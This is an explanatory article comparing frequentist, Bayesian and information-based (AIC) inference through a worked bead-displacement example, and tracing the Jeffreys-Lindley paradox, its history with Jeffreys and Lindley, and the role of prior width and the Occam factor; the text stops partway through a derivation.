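# Bayesian, frequentist and information-based inference, and the Lindley paradox

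## What does each of the three kinds of inference compute?

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about something unknown, such as the size of an effect, from data that vary by chance. Frequentist methods are based on how often a procedure would go wrong if researchers used it repeatedly. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data arrive. Information-based methods, the newest of the three, rank models by how well they should predict new data. When the task is to estimate a quantity and its margin of error, the three usually give such similar answers that the choice between them doesn't matter. They can disagree about whether a model needs an extra unknown parameter. The best-known example of this disagreement is the Lindley paradox, which the British statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957.

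### The bead

LaMont and Wiggins (2016), in *The Lindley paradox*, use an example from biophysics that can be worked out by hand. An experimenter knows the position of a bead almost exactly and calls it zero. Something then disturbs the bead, and the experimenter measures its position n times. Each measurement equals the true position μ plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known standard deviation σ. To decide whether the bead moved, the experimenter compares two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H0, fixes μ at zero and so has no unknown parameter. The alternative, H1, leaves μ unknown.

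Suppose n = 100, σ = 1, and the measurements average x̄ = 0.3. If the experimenter repeated the series many times, the average would scatter around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√n = 0.1, called the standard error. The observed mean therefore lies z = 0.3/0.1 = 3 standard errors from zero.

All three kinds of inference make use of the likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the observed data, read as a function of the model's parameters. (For continuous measurements it is strictly a probability density.) For the bead it is proportional to

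exp[−n(x̄ − μ)² / 2σ²].

This curve peaks at μ = x̄, so 0.3 is the maximum likelihood estimate, the displacement under which the data are most probable. At μ = 0 the curve is lower by a factor of exp(z²/2), so the data are about 90 times as probable under a displacement of 0.3 as under no displacement. This ratio overstates the evidence for H1, because the experimenter picked 0.3 after seeing the data. The three approaches differ largely in how they allow for this.

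### Frequentist tests

In frequentist inference, μ is a fixed but unknown number, and only the data are random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), this is because frequentists take a probability to be the rate at which something happens over many repetitions, and a hypothesis has no such rate because it is either true in all of them or false in all of them. A frequentist therefore never computes the probability that the bead moved, only how the sample mean would vary over repetitions if the bead had not moved.

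The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher used this scatter to measure evidence. He chose a test statistic, here the size of z regardless of sign, and calculated the p-value, which is the probability, if H0 is true, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. For a bead that has not moved, z lands three or more standard errors from zero about once in 370 repetitions, so z = 3 gives p = 0.0027. Fisher took a small p-value as grounds for disbelieving H0, since either something very rare has happened or H0 is false. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925; reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), he called it convenient to draw the line at p = 0.05, where z is 1.96. *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) quotes a 1926 passage in which he offers 2% and 1% to anyone who wants a stricter standard.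 Fisher held that a p-value above the line failed to disprove H0 but did not support it.

Fisher specified no alternative hypothesis, but it is hard to see how he could do without one entirely. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, illustrates this with ten tosses of a coin. If the coin is fair, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1/1024, and so does any other specific sequence. Ten heads looks suspicious only to someone who already has a biased coin in mind and therefore counts heads. Similarly, an experimenter who summarizes the bead data with z has already chosen displacement as the kind of departure to look for.

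Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, made the alternative hypothesis explicit. They wrote that no test based on probability "can by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis, but that a test can provide a rule of behaviour that will not lead to error too often in the long run. The two possible errors are rejecting H0 when it is true and accepting it when it is false. Before seeing any data, the experimenter fixes the significance level α, the rate of the first error that she will tolerate. Among all the rules with that α, she then looks for the one with the greatest power, which is the probability of rejecting H0 when the alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson proved that for two fully specified hypotheses, the most powerful rule is to reject H0 when the ratio of the alternative's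 likelihood to that of H0 exceeds a cutoff.

The bead can be displaced in either direction, so the usual rule at α = 0.05 is to reject H0 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This rule detects a true displacement of 0.3 about 85% of the time, but a true displacement of 0.1 only about 17% of the time. The investigator decides how to balance false rejections against missed displacements. Neyman and Pearson compared this decision to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on whether it is worse to punish the innocent or to free the guilty.

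Fisher's procedure and Neyman and Pearson's use the same distribution of z and are easy to confuse. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) describes them as essentially the same mathematically but different philosophically. They differ in what an experimenter may report. After finding z = 3, a follower of Fisher reports p = 0.0027 and regards it as stronger evidence than p = 0.04 would have been. A follower of Neyman and Pearson reports that she has rejected H0 by a rule that wrongly rejects 5% of true null hypotheses, and she would report the same for z = 2 or z = 6.

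Hubbard and Bayarri show how reading a p-value as an error rate misleads people. They imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs work. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, typically about half involve drugs that do nothing, and the share cannot fall below about 22%. Testing at α = 0.05 still ensures that, in the long run, at most 5% of useless drugs pass the test, but that is a share of the useless drugs, whereas the 22% and the half are shares of the trials with a given result. The confusion is common enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the p-value" among the usual names for α.

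Fisher and Neyman never settled their disagreement about tests. Fisher thought acceptance rules suited factory quality control, where decisions are final, but not science, where opinions stay open to revision. Neyman replied that a purely probabilistic theory of tests must include alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error. *R.A. Fisher* (2018), a post on the Error Statistics blog, reprints the summaries of their exchange. Researchers today mostly set a 5% threshold and also report the p-value, a hybrid that neither man would have endorsed. The two schools agree, however, on whether z passes 1.96, and this is the frequentist result that conflicts with the Bayesian one.

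### Bayesian probabilities

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, so can say how probable it is that the bead moved. The observed data are fixed, and the uncertainty is about μ and whether H0 or H1 is true.

To calculate such a probability, a Bayesian needs a starting probability for the hypothesis, because the probability of the data given the hypothesis isn't enough. Sprenger illustrates this with a blood donor who tests positive for HIV. The test is right 99% of the time, and one donor in ten thousand is infected. Healthy donors are so numerous that they supply nearly all the positives, so this donor's chance of infection is only about 1%. Aris Spanos, a defender of frequentist testing, objects that the example proves little about tests, because whether a donor is infected is an event within a population, with a real frequency, while a frequentist hypothesis describes the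 mechanism that generates the data. The objection is reasonable for the bead, since there is no population of disturbed beads in which to measure how often they move. A Bayesian's starting probability for H0 must therefore come from judgement or convention.

In the bead problem the Bayesian needs such probabilities, called priors, at two levels. The first is a prior for μ within H1, commonly a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the prior width. A large τ expresses vague knowledge of the displacement. The second is a prior for the models, and many analysts give H0 and H1 a probability of one half each.

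Bayes' theorem then turns the prior for μ into a posterior, the distribution of μ after taking account of the data:

posterior(μ) = likelihood(μ) × prior(μ) / marginal likelihood of H1.

The posterior for the bead is again normal. Its mean is x̄ multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, and its variance is 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²).

The marginal likelihood in the denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so that each possible displacement counts in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand. H0 has nothing to average over, and its marginal likelihood is just the likelihood at μ = 0. Dividing the marginal likelihood of H0 by that of H1 gives the Bayes factor, BF01. Values above 1 favour H0. The Bayes factor converts the odds on the two models before the data into the odds after them:

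posterior odds of H0 = BF01 × prior odds of H0.

With τ = 1, the bead data give BF01 = 0.12. Starting from even odds, the probability that the bead stayed put drops to about 10%. The data favour H1 by a factor of less than nine, compared with 90 for the best-fitting displacement alone. The factor is smaller because it averages over all the displacements this prior allows, and most of them fit the data much worse than 0.3 does.

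### Predictive accuracy and AIC

Someone who takes the information-based approach wants a model that will predict new measurements well, whether or not the model is true. The yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution of a measurement X and q is the distribution a model assigns to it, the divergence is

D(p, q) = average of [log p(X) − log q(X)],

with the average taken over X drawn from p. It is zero when the model matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise, and it grows as the model gives lower probability to what actually tends to happen. If the bead's true displacement is μ₀ and a model predicts with the value μ, the divergence for one measurement is (μ − μ₀)²/2σ².

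We can't calculate this directly because it depends on the unknown truth. But the term with log p is the same for every model, so to rank models we only need to estimate the average of log q on new data. The obvious estimate is the model's log likelihood on the data in hand, using its best-fitting parameters. That estimate is too high, and for the bead we can see exactly by how much.

The fitted value x̄ reflects the errors in this sample, so its log likelihood on these n measurements is higher than that of the true value μ₀ by n(x̄ − μ₀)²/2σ². Over repeated samples, (x̄ − μ₀)² averages σ²/n, so the difference averages one half. On n new measurements, the log likelihood of x̄ is lower than that of μ₀ by one half on average. The log likelihood on the old data therefore overstates the fitted model's performance on new data by one unit on average. In large samples and well-behaved models, each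 fitted parameter adds about one unit to this overstatement, so a model with K fitted parameters has a total overstatement of about K.

Akaike's information criterion, AIC, subtracts the excess. On the scale that LaMont and Wiggins use,

AIC = −(maximum log likelihood) + K,

and the model with the lower value is the better bet. (Most software doubles both terms, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) Letting μ vary raises the log likelihood of the bead data by z²/2 = 4.5 and costs 1, so H1 wins by 3.5.

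The information-based calculation involves no prior. It treats both the data in hand and future data as random draws from a fixed true distribution. It compares how well the two models predict, which is not quite the same as asking whether the bead moved. Over n new measurements, predicting with μ = 0 lowers the expected log likelihood by nμ₀²/2σ² relative to the true distribution, where μ₀ is the true displacement. Predicting with a fitted μ lowers it by one half on average. Fitting therefore predicts better on average only if the true displacement is larger than one standard error, which is 0.1 here. If the bead had moved by 0.05, H0 would be false but would still predict better.

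### Different questions

Sprenger borrows from the biostatistician Richard Royall three questions that a statistical analysis might answer: what to believe, what to do, and when data count as evidence. Bayesians begin with belief and derive the other answers from it. Neyman and Pearson were concerned with what to do, and Fisher with evidence. Royall's list does not include prediction, which is the aim behind AIC.

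Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about a parameter is in the likelihood of the observed data. Bayesian updating is consistent with this principle, but p-values violate it because they also count more extreme results that did not occur.

This division into three is one of several classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats classical (that is, frequentist) and Bayesian statistics as the two major theories. *Philosophy of Statistics*, the handbook by Gabbay, Thagard and colleagues (2011), has four paradigms, which are Bayesian, classical, likelihood-based and "Akaikean". Lillestøl (2014), in *Statistical inference*, counts five by listing Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, early Bayesians, modern Bayesians and likelihood inference separately, and he leaves out Akaike. Otsuka's textbook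 comes closest to the division here, with a chapter each on Bayesian statistics, classical statistics and model selection.

Likelihood-based inference deserves a separate listing because its supporters measure evidence by the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods and refuse to use priors. This works well for comparing a displacement of 0 with a displacement of 0.3, but H1 as a whole has no single likelihood until someone decides how to weight the possible values of μ. Sprenger observes that likelihoodists must either supply these weights, which in effect makes them Bayesians, or find another measure of evidence.

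### One answer when estimating

Suppose everyone accepts H1 and only wants to know how far the bead moved. A frequentist reports the sample mean and a 95% confidence interval, which contains every value of μ that a test at the 5% level would not reject. A Bayesian reports the posterior mean and the central interval containing 95% of the posterior probability. AIC doesn't define an interval, and its users generally report the maximum likelihood estimate and a standard error calculated from the curvature of the log likelihood. The results for n = 100, σ = 1 and x̄ = 0.3 are as follows.

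| Method | Estimate of μ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Information-based (maximum likelihood) | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Bayesian, τ = 10 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Bayesian, τ = 1 | 0.297 | 0.102 to 0.492 |
| Bayesian, τ = 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.011 to 0.289 |

With a vague prior, the frequentist and Bayesian 95% intervals match to three decimals, but the 95% means something different in each. For the frequentist, it is the share of intervals that would contain the true displacement if the experiment were repeated many times, while for the Bayesian it is the probability, given the prior, that the displacement lies in this interval. An experimenter who only needs to know where the bead is can ignore the difference.

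The last row is the exception because its prior width, 0.1, equals the standard error. The prior therefore has as much weight as all hundred measurements and moves the estimate halfway to zero. Even this disagreement shrinks with more data. With 10,000 measurements averaging 0.3, the same prior would give an estimate of 0.297.

### Comparing models of different size

Deciding between H0 and H1 is a different kind of problem, partly because fit alone cannot settle it. H0 is the special case of H1 with μ set to zero, so the best fit under H1 is never worse, and it is better whenever the sample mean is not exactly zero. Even if the bead never moved, freeing μ raises the log likelihood by one half on average. An experimenter who went by fit alone would always conclude that the bead had moved. The extra parameter therefore has to be penalized, and each approach derives the penalty differently,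 so the penalties need not be equal. Frequentists set it by how often chance alone would produce so large an improvement in fit. Bayesians get it by averaging the likelihood over the prior. In AIC, it is the amount by which the fit is expected to overstate predictive accuracy.

The prior also plays a different part in estimation than in model comparison. When a Bayesian estimates μ, the prior appears in both the numerator of Bayes' theorem and the marginal likelihood in the denominator. Raising τ from 1 to 10 makes the prior ten times as wide and lowers its height near 0.3 to roughly a tenth. The numerator and denominator shrink by nearly the same factor, so the estimate moves by only 0.003. When a Bayesian compares models, the marginal likelihood is the quantity compared rather than just a normalizing constant. With the same hundred measurements, raising τ lowers the marginal likelihood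 of H1 by a factor of nearly ten, and H0 has no prior width to offset the change. The p-value and AIC do not change.

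## How can the same data reject a hypothesis and make it more probable?

With a hundred measurements averaging 0.3, the test and the Bayes factor both indicate that the bead moved. They can disagree when the result is closer to the significance threshold, and the disagreement grows with the sample size. We can show this by deriving the Bayes factor for the bead and then holding z at 1.96 while n increases.

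### The Bayes factor for the bead

The measurements bear on μ only through their mean x̄, so we need only the probability density that each model gives to x̄. Under H0, x̄ is normal around zero with variance σ²/n. Under H1, x̄ is the sum of two independent normal quantities, the true displacement with variance τ² and the average error with variance σ²/n. It is therefore normal around zero with variance τ² + σ²/n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at the observed mean:

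BF01 = [√(n/2πσ²) · exp(−nx̄²/2σ²)] / [√(1/2π(τ² + σ²/n)) · exp(−x̄²/2(τ² + σ²/n))].

The square roots combine to √(1 + nτ²/σ²). For the exponentials, we substitute x̄² = z²σ²/n. The exponent for H0 becomes −z²/2, and the one for H1 becomes −(z²/2) · σ²/(σ² + nτ²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

BF01 = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) · exp[−(z²/2) · nτ²/(σ² + nτ²)].

The p-value depends only on z. In the Bayes factor, z appears only in the exponential, which is never less than exp(−z²/2), or 0.147 for z = 1.96. The square root grows without limit as n increases, so for any z, however large, a big enough n makes the Bayes factor favour H0 as strongly as one likes.

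When nτ² is much larger than σ², the formula is approximately (τ√n/σ) · exp(−z²/2). Robert Cousins uses this version in his review, *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013). He points out that the exponential factor, which compares H0 with only the best-fitting displacement, does not depend on n for a given z and agrees with the p-value. The disagreement therefore comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior instead of taking its maximum.

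### Holding z at 1.96

Suppose several experimenters take different numbers of measurements, and each finds a mean 1.96 standard errors from zero. Each reports p = 0.05 and barely rejects H0 at the 5% level. The table shows what a Bayesian concludes from the same results with τ = σ and even prior odds. Its third column gives the share of the prior under H1 on displacements that fit the data better than zero does. These are the displacements between 0 and 2x̄, since the likelihood is symmetric around x̄.

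| n | Sample mean | Share of H1's prior that fits better than zero | BF01 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620σ | 39% | 0.58 | 37% |
| 42 | 0.302σ | 23% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.196σ | 15% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.062σ | 4.9% | 4.64 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196σ | 1.6% | 14.7 | 94% |
| 16,816 | 0.0151σ | 1.2% | 19.0 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.0062σ | 0.5% | 46.3 | 98% |

Ten measurements count mildly against H0, and 42 leave the odds where they were. In larger samples, the result that rejects H0 also makes it more probable. The figure of 16,816 comes from Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, who looked for the smallest sample in which a result significant at 5% leaves H0 with a probability of 95%. The corresponding sample for 1% and 99% is about 7.5 million. (Lovric's table has 2.2 million, which does not satisfy the formula.)

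The second column largely explains the reversal. If z stays the same while n grows, the sample mean must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With ten thousand measurements it is only 0.0196σ. The mean would land that close to zero 95% of the time if the bead never moved, but only 1.6% of the time if the bead moved by an amount drawn from the prior, because most displacements in the prior are far larger. The observed mean is at the edge of that range, where H0 predicts it poorly but H1 predicts it even worse.

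Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, give the same explanation. As n grows at a fixed p-value, more of the displacements allowed by H1 become incompatible with the data, which lowers H1's average performance. The share of the prior that remains compatible is called the Occam factor because it penalizes a model for being vague about its parameter. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, notes that if z is fixed, the Bayes factor goes to infinity with n for almost any prior on the parameter, not just the normal prior used here.

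Estimates of μ would not reveal the reversal. With ten thousand measurements and z = 1.96, the frequentist 95% interval and the Bayesian interval under H1 both start almost exactly at zero. If the bead moved, the probability that it moved in the positive direction is 97.5%. A Bayesian can accept this and still believe that the bead probably did not move. Wagenmakers and Ly constructed three data sets to show this. In each, the odds that an effect is positive rather than negative are 48 to 1, but the odds that there is an effect fall from 2 to 1 in favour with 20 observations, to even with 82, to 2 to 1 against with 332.

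### An example with births

A problem on the textbook page *2.8 Exercises* has the same structure but uses counts, so there is no σ to specify. In one city, 49,581 of 98,451 newborns (50.36%) are boys. H0 fixes the probability of a boy at one half, while H1 gives it a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

Under H0, the expected number of boys is 49,225.5 with a standard deviation of 156.9. The observed number is 355.5 higher, so z = 2.27 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.023. A test at the 5% level rejects H0.

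The Bayes factor compares the probability of exactly 49,581 boys under each model. Under H0 it is about 1 in 5,125. Under H1, averaging over the uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 98,451 equally probable, so the probability is 1 in 98,452. The probability under H0 is 19.2 times as large, so if the two hypotheses start at even odds, H0 has a posterior probability of 95%.

A probability of 50.36% would fit these births 13 times as well as one half. But only values between 50% and 50.72% fit better than one half, and they make up less than 1% of the prior. The rest of the prior lies on values that fit worse, nearly all of them much worse. The example is artificial as a study of births, because demographers have long known that about 51% of babies are boys, and nobody would give 5% and 51% the same prior weight. With the same data, a prior confined to realistic values would produce a different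 Bayes factor.

### When the two methods disagree

We can find the value of z at which the Bayes factor is neutral by setting BF01 to 1:

z² = (1 + σ²/nτ²) · ln(1 + nτ²/σ²).

If z is above 1.96 but below this break-even value, the test rejects H0 while the Bayes factor favours H0. The range widens slowly with n because the break-even value grows like the square root of log n. The following ranges are for τ = σ and even prior odds.

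| n | Test rejects H0, Bayes factor favours it | Test rejects H0, its posterior is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 to 2.16 | none |
| 1,000 | 1.96 to 2.63 | none |
| 10,000 | 1.96 to 3.04 | none |
| 100,000 | 1.96 to 3.39 | 1.96 to 2.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 to 3.72 | 1.96 to 2.82 |

The opposite conflict can occur in samples smaller than 42. With ten measurements, the break-even value is 1.62, so a z of 1.8 slightly favours H1 although the test does not reject H0.

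If a bead really moved, an experimenter who keeps measuring it will eventually find that the two methods agree. Suppose the true displacement is 0.05σ. The expected z is then 0.05√n, which grows much faster than the break-even value. A typical result becomes significant at about 1,540 measurements, and the Bayes factor begins to favour H1 at about 3,200. After 10,000 measurements, z is around 5 and the Bayes factor favours H1 by about 2,700 to 1. A smaller displacement takes more measurements. The rows of the first table therefore describe different experiments, each with a smaller estimate than the last, rather than one experiment as it continues.

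### Jeffreys's tests

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, found the conflict in the 1930s while looking for a better significance test. In a 1934 letter to Fisher, which Wagenmakers and Ly quote, he described fitting curves to the travel times of earthquake waves. The custom was to keep the last term of a curve if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and he thought the rule should be justified by an argument. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1935) repeated the complaint and set out to derive a criterion from probability theory.

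Jeffreys already had the most important ingredient, a probability for H0 of its own. The philosopher C. D. Broad had shown in 1918 why this matters. Laplace's rule makes every possible number of cases with a property equally probable. Under this rule, someone who inspects 1,000 members of a class of a million and finds the property in all of them should still give only about a 0.1% probability to the law that every member has it. To avoid this result, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving a general law some positive probability from the start. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the conceptual origin of the Bayes factor test to three papers that Wrinch and Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923, and also credit the geneticist Haldane with a contribution.

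Jeffreys wrote K for the quantity we call BF01. If a new parameter could lie anywhere in a range of length m, and the data give an estimate a with standard error s, his approximate formula was

K = m / (s√(2π)) · exp(−a²/2s²).

Since s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the factor in front grows like √n, as in the bead problem. In 1936 he published a table of the critical ratio a/s for a parameter fitted by least squares, using a version of the test in which K = 1 when (a/s)² = ln(2n/π). The ratio is 1.36 for 10 observations, 2.04 for 100, 2.54 for 1,000, 2.96 for 10,000 and 3.33 for 100,000. In large samples, these values are within about 0.1 of the break-even values for the bead, although his prior was different. He warned that anyone who always used two standard errors as the threshold would, with 100,000 observations, accept coefficients that the data had made less probable.

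Jeffreys explained the √n as an allowance for selection, because the investigator chooses the best-fitting value after seeing the data. The size of the allowance depends on how finely the data can distinguish between values. Suppose the range m is 10σ long. With 100 measurements, the standard error is 0.1σ, and the prior probability that a real displacement lies within one standard error of zero is 2%. With 10,000 measurements, that probability is 0.2%. An estimate that close to zero is expected under H0 but is a coincidence under H1, and the coincidence becomes more remarkable as the measurements improve. If the estimate is many standard errors from zero, H0 requires the greater coincidence. Jeffreys advised accepting whichever hypothesis requires the smaller coincidence.

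Jeffreys also argued that to justify keeping the threshold at a fixed number of standard errors, someone would have to hold one of two beliefs. The first is that the prior probability of H0 depends on how many observations the investigator happens to take, which he called absurd. The second is that a real effect remains equally likely to exceed the standard error as further measurements shrink that error. This could be reasonable if researchers chose their sample sizes to match the effects they expected, but Jeffreys was thinking of effects whose size is unrelated to the number of observations.

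Jeffreys expected his tests and Fisher's to disagree rarely in practice. In 1938 he calculated K for results exactly at Fisher's 5% point and found that it never fell below about 0.5, or odds of 2 to 1 against H0. (The bead formula with τ = σ gives almost the same minimum, 0.47, at n = 3.) He considered Fisher's rule reasonable up to about 30 observations. He wrote that in very large samples there would be cases in which "a new parameter is asserted on evidence that is actually against it". But his *Theory of Probability* (1939) describes opposite decisions as "very rare", and he told Fisher that the two of them would disagree only "once in a blue moon". He had met one real case of disagreement, in the orbit of Venus.

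Lovric thinks Jeffreys was too optimistic, because data sets with millions of observations are now common. His sample sizes show how much data a conflict requires if z is exactly at the threshold, not how often the methods disagree. For the bead, with n = 10,000 and τ = σ, they disagree when z is between 1.96 and 3.04. This happens 4.8% of the time if H0 is true, and 0.9% of the time if H1 is true with a displacement drawn from the prior. If each hypothesis is true in half of all experiments, the methods disagree in about 2.8% of them. H0 is true in 85% of those cases, so the Bayes factor is usually right when they disagree.

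With more data, the overall rate falls slightly, towards 2.5%. So Jeffreys was right that someone analysing a single data set will seldom see the conflict, even with a very large sample. Someone who tests a thousand true null hypotheses, each with 10,000 observations, will see it about 48 times. The conflict would also be more common in a field where real effects are mostly tiny, since many estimates would lie two or three standard errors from zero.

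### Lindley's paper

Lindley attended Jeffreys's lectures at Cambridge in 1946–47, as he recalled in *Comment* (2009). According to Wagenmakers and Ly, he first came across the effect in 1953, while he was still a frequentist. He was looking for tests that minimize a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, and found that their critical value had to rise slowly with n. Jeffreys pointed out in a published comment that the same was true of his own tests, and Lindley replied that their ideas were closer than he had thought.

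In *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), Lindley fixed the significance level and calculated the posterior probability of H0. He gave H0 a prior probability c and spread the rest evenly over an interval. He showed that for any c above zero and any significance level α, there is a sample size at which a result just significant at α leaves H0 with a posterior probability of 1 − α. If H0 is μ = 0 and α is 5%, an investigator can be "95% confident" that μ is not zero, in the sense that the 95% confidence interval just excludes zero, and also believe with 95% probability that μ is zero.

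Lindley traced the conflict to the difference between an area and a height. The p-value is the area under the tails of H0's distribution, from the observed value outwards, and is 5% whenever z is 1.96. Bayes' theorem uses the height of each hypothesis's distribution at the observed value. For the bead, as n goes from 10 to 10,000 with z fixed, H0's distribution narrows and its height at the observed mean rises from 0.18/σ to 5.8/σ. The height of H1's distribution there rises only from 0.32/σ to 0.40/σ. Lindley argued that the heights are the relevant quantities once an investigator knows the exact observed value.

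Lindley's numerical table, for σ = 1 and c = ½, shows the same pattern as the table for the bead, but the posterior probability of H0 rises more slowly. It is 0.369 at n = 100, 0.503 at 300, 0.854 at 10,000 and 0.949 at 100,000. The rise is slower because Lindley left out a factor for the length of his interval, an error that the statistician M. S. Bartlett corrected the same year. Leaving it out amounts to assuming a length of 1, which gives a narrower prior than the normal one with τ = σ.

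Lindley also wrote that the full contrast between 5% and 95% needs a sample of about 10,000, but his table puts it just beyond 100,000, and Lovric calculates 105,685. The same error affects Lindley's example of a telepathy experiment in which a subject without special powers guesses correctly one time in five. He wrote that if 1,600 trials gave a result just significant at 5%, the probability of no telepathy would rise from one half to 95%. His table implies about 85% for 1,600 trials, and reaching 95% would take nearly 17,000. Neither mistake affects the argument, since the posterior probability still tends to 1 as the sample grows.

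Lindley used the result to answer a question about stopping rules. An experimenter who keeps measuring until z reaches 1.96 will eventually succeed even if H0 is true, so an ordinary p-value is misleading unless she adjusts it for the stopping rule. A Bayesian analysis ignores the stopping rule, so it seems open to the same abuse. Lindley explained that she will usually reach 1.96 early if μ is not zero, when it counts against H0, but will typically need a larger sample if μ is zero, and in a larger sample the same z counts in favour of H0. Lindley acknowledged that this protection works only on average, because a significant result can also occur in the first few measurements when H0 is true.

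### Priority and the case for the √n

Lindley said in his paper that the paradox was not essentially new and cited Jeffreys, but added that Jeffreys had stressed the similarity of his tests to Fisher's and had not emphasized the discrepancies. Wagenmakers and Ly dispute this. They reviewed 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957 and found that he repeatedly argued that no fixed multiple of the standard error can serve as a criterion. Lindley seems not to have known how often Jeffreys had argued this. In his obituary of Jeffreys, he wrote that the paradox was "erroneously associated with my name" and said that it took up two sentences of *Theory of Probability*. He later admitted that he had attended the lectures without fully appreciating what Jeffreys was saying.

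The quotations that Wagenmakers and Ly collect show that Jeffreys knew the formula, the conflict and its explanation two decades before Lindley. But they give Lindley too little credit for emphasising the conflict. Jeffreys insisted on the theoretical difference but repeatedly told readers that it would hardly ever matter, and Cousins finds it curious that he played it down. Wagenmakers and Ly suggest that Jeffreys treated p = 0.05 as equivalent to K = 1, the point where the data favour neither hypothesis, so that the two methods seemed to agree for ordinary samples. In the 1939 appendix, however, he compared the 5% point to K = 0.32, or about 3 to 1 against H0. Lindley compared the significance level directly with the posterior probability of H0, which makes the contrast much more striking.

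Jeffreys also did not regard the √n as a defect. He thought an investigator should become more confident that a parameter is zero if the estimate stays within its standard error of zero as observations accumulate, and he called this "a satisfactory feature" of his test. For example, five heads in ten tosses are weak evidence that a coin is fair, and 500 in 1,000 are much stronger evidence. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads under H1, the Bayes factors in favor of a fair coin are 2.7 and 25. Because a perfect match to H0 is stronger evidence in a larger sample, a larger z is needed to offset it. The break-even value must therefore rise with n if the evidence for a true H0 is to accumulate without limit.

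Fisher took the opposite view of p-values, writing in 1934 that an accurately calculated probability already makes full allowance for sample size, so only its value should influence our judgement. The statistician I. J. Good devised an example against this view that does not put a prior on a continuous parameter. In a simplified version from Wagenmakers and Ly, a bag holds ten balls, each white or black, and H0 states that five are white. Someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each. Getting 120 white in 200 draws, 429 in 780 or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006 in every case. The nearest rival hypothesis is that six balls are white. The 200 draws favour it over H0 by 56 to 1, and the 780 draws hardly distinguish between the two. In the 19,000 draws, 51% of the balls are white, which favours H0 by a factor of about 10¹³⁵.

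As Wagenmakers and Ly note, a frequentist could respond that the bag's contents call for a different test statistic, such as the likelihood ratio between five white balls and the best-fitting rival. That ratio would give a sensible answer here because the possible contents are few and widely spaced. For the bead, it could never favour H0, because H1 allows every displacement. The bag example therefore refutes Fisher's claim that a p-value means the same at every sample size, but it doesn't show how much weight each possible displacement should get under H1.

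## Why does the verdict depend on the width of the prior?

A hundred measurements averaging 0.3 favour H1 by more than eight to one if we set τ = σ, but favour H0 by eleven to one if we set τ = 100σ. Yet both priors lead to almost identical conclusions about how far the bead moved, if it moved. We can see why by splitting the marginal likelihood into a part that measures fit and a part that depends on the prior.

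### The Occam factor

If the likelihood is a narrow peak inside a wide prior, its average over the prior is roughly the height of the peak times the share of the prior that lies under it. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes this as

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor.

For one parameter with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. MacKay suggests thinking of a model as a set of separate submodels, one for each parameter value that can be distinguished using the data. Only one submodel remains plausible after the data are observed, and the Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels.

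For the bead and its normal prior, the factor has an exact form:

Occam factor = [1/√(1 + nτ²/σ²)] · exp[−(z²/2) · σ²/(σ² + nτ²)].

The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the posterior divided by that of the prior. The exponential is close to 1 unless the estimate lies far in the tails of the prior. With τ = σ, the Occam factor is 0.095, which reduces the advantage of the best-fitting displacement from 90-fold to 8.6-fold. With τ = 10σ, it is 0.010, and the advantage disappears.

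MacKay explains the penalty by what each model predicts before the data arrive. Every model has a total probability of one to distribute over the possible results. Under H0, the sample mean has a 95% probability of falling within about 0.2σ of zero. Under H1, the 95% range extends to about 2σ either side of zero if τ = σ, and to 196σ if τ = 100σ. A model that allows for more results must give each of them less probability, so the penalty arises without anyone adding a preference for simplicity.

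### Fit minus information gained

The split into best fit and Occam factor has an exact counterpart that holds for any model and prior. We can rearrange Bayes' theorem to read

log marginal likelihood = log likelihood(μ) − log[posterior(μ)/prior(μ)].

This is true for every μ, so it stays true if we average the right-hand side over the posterior:

log marginal likelihood = posterior average of log likelihood − D(posterior, prior).

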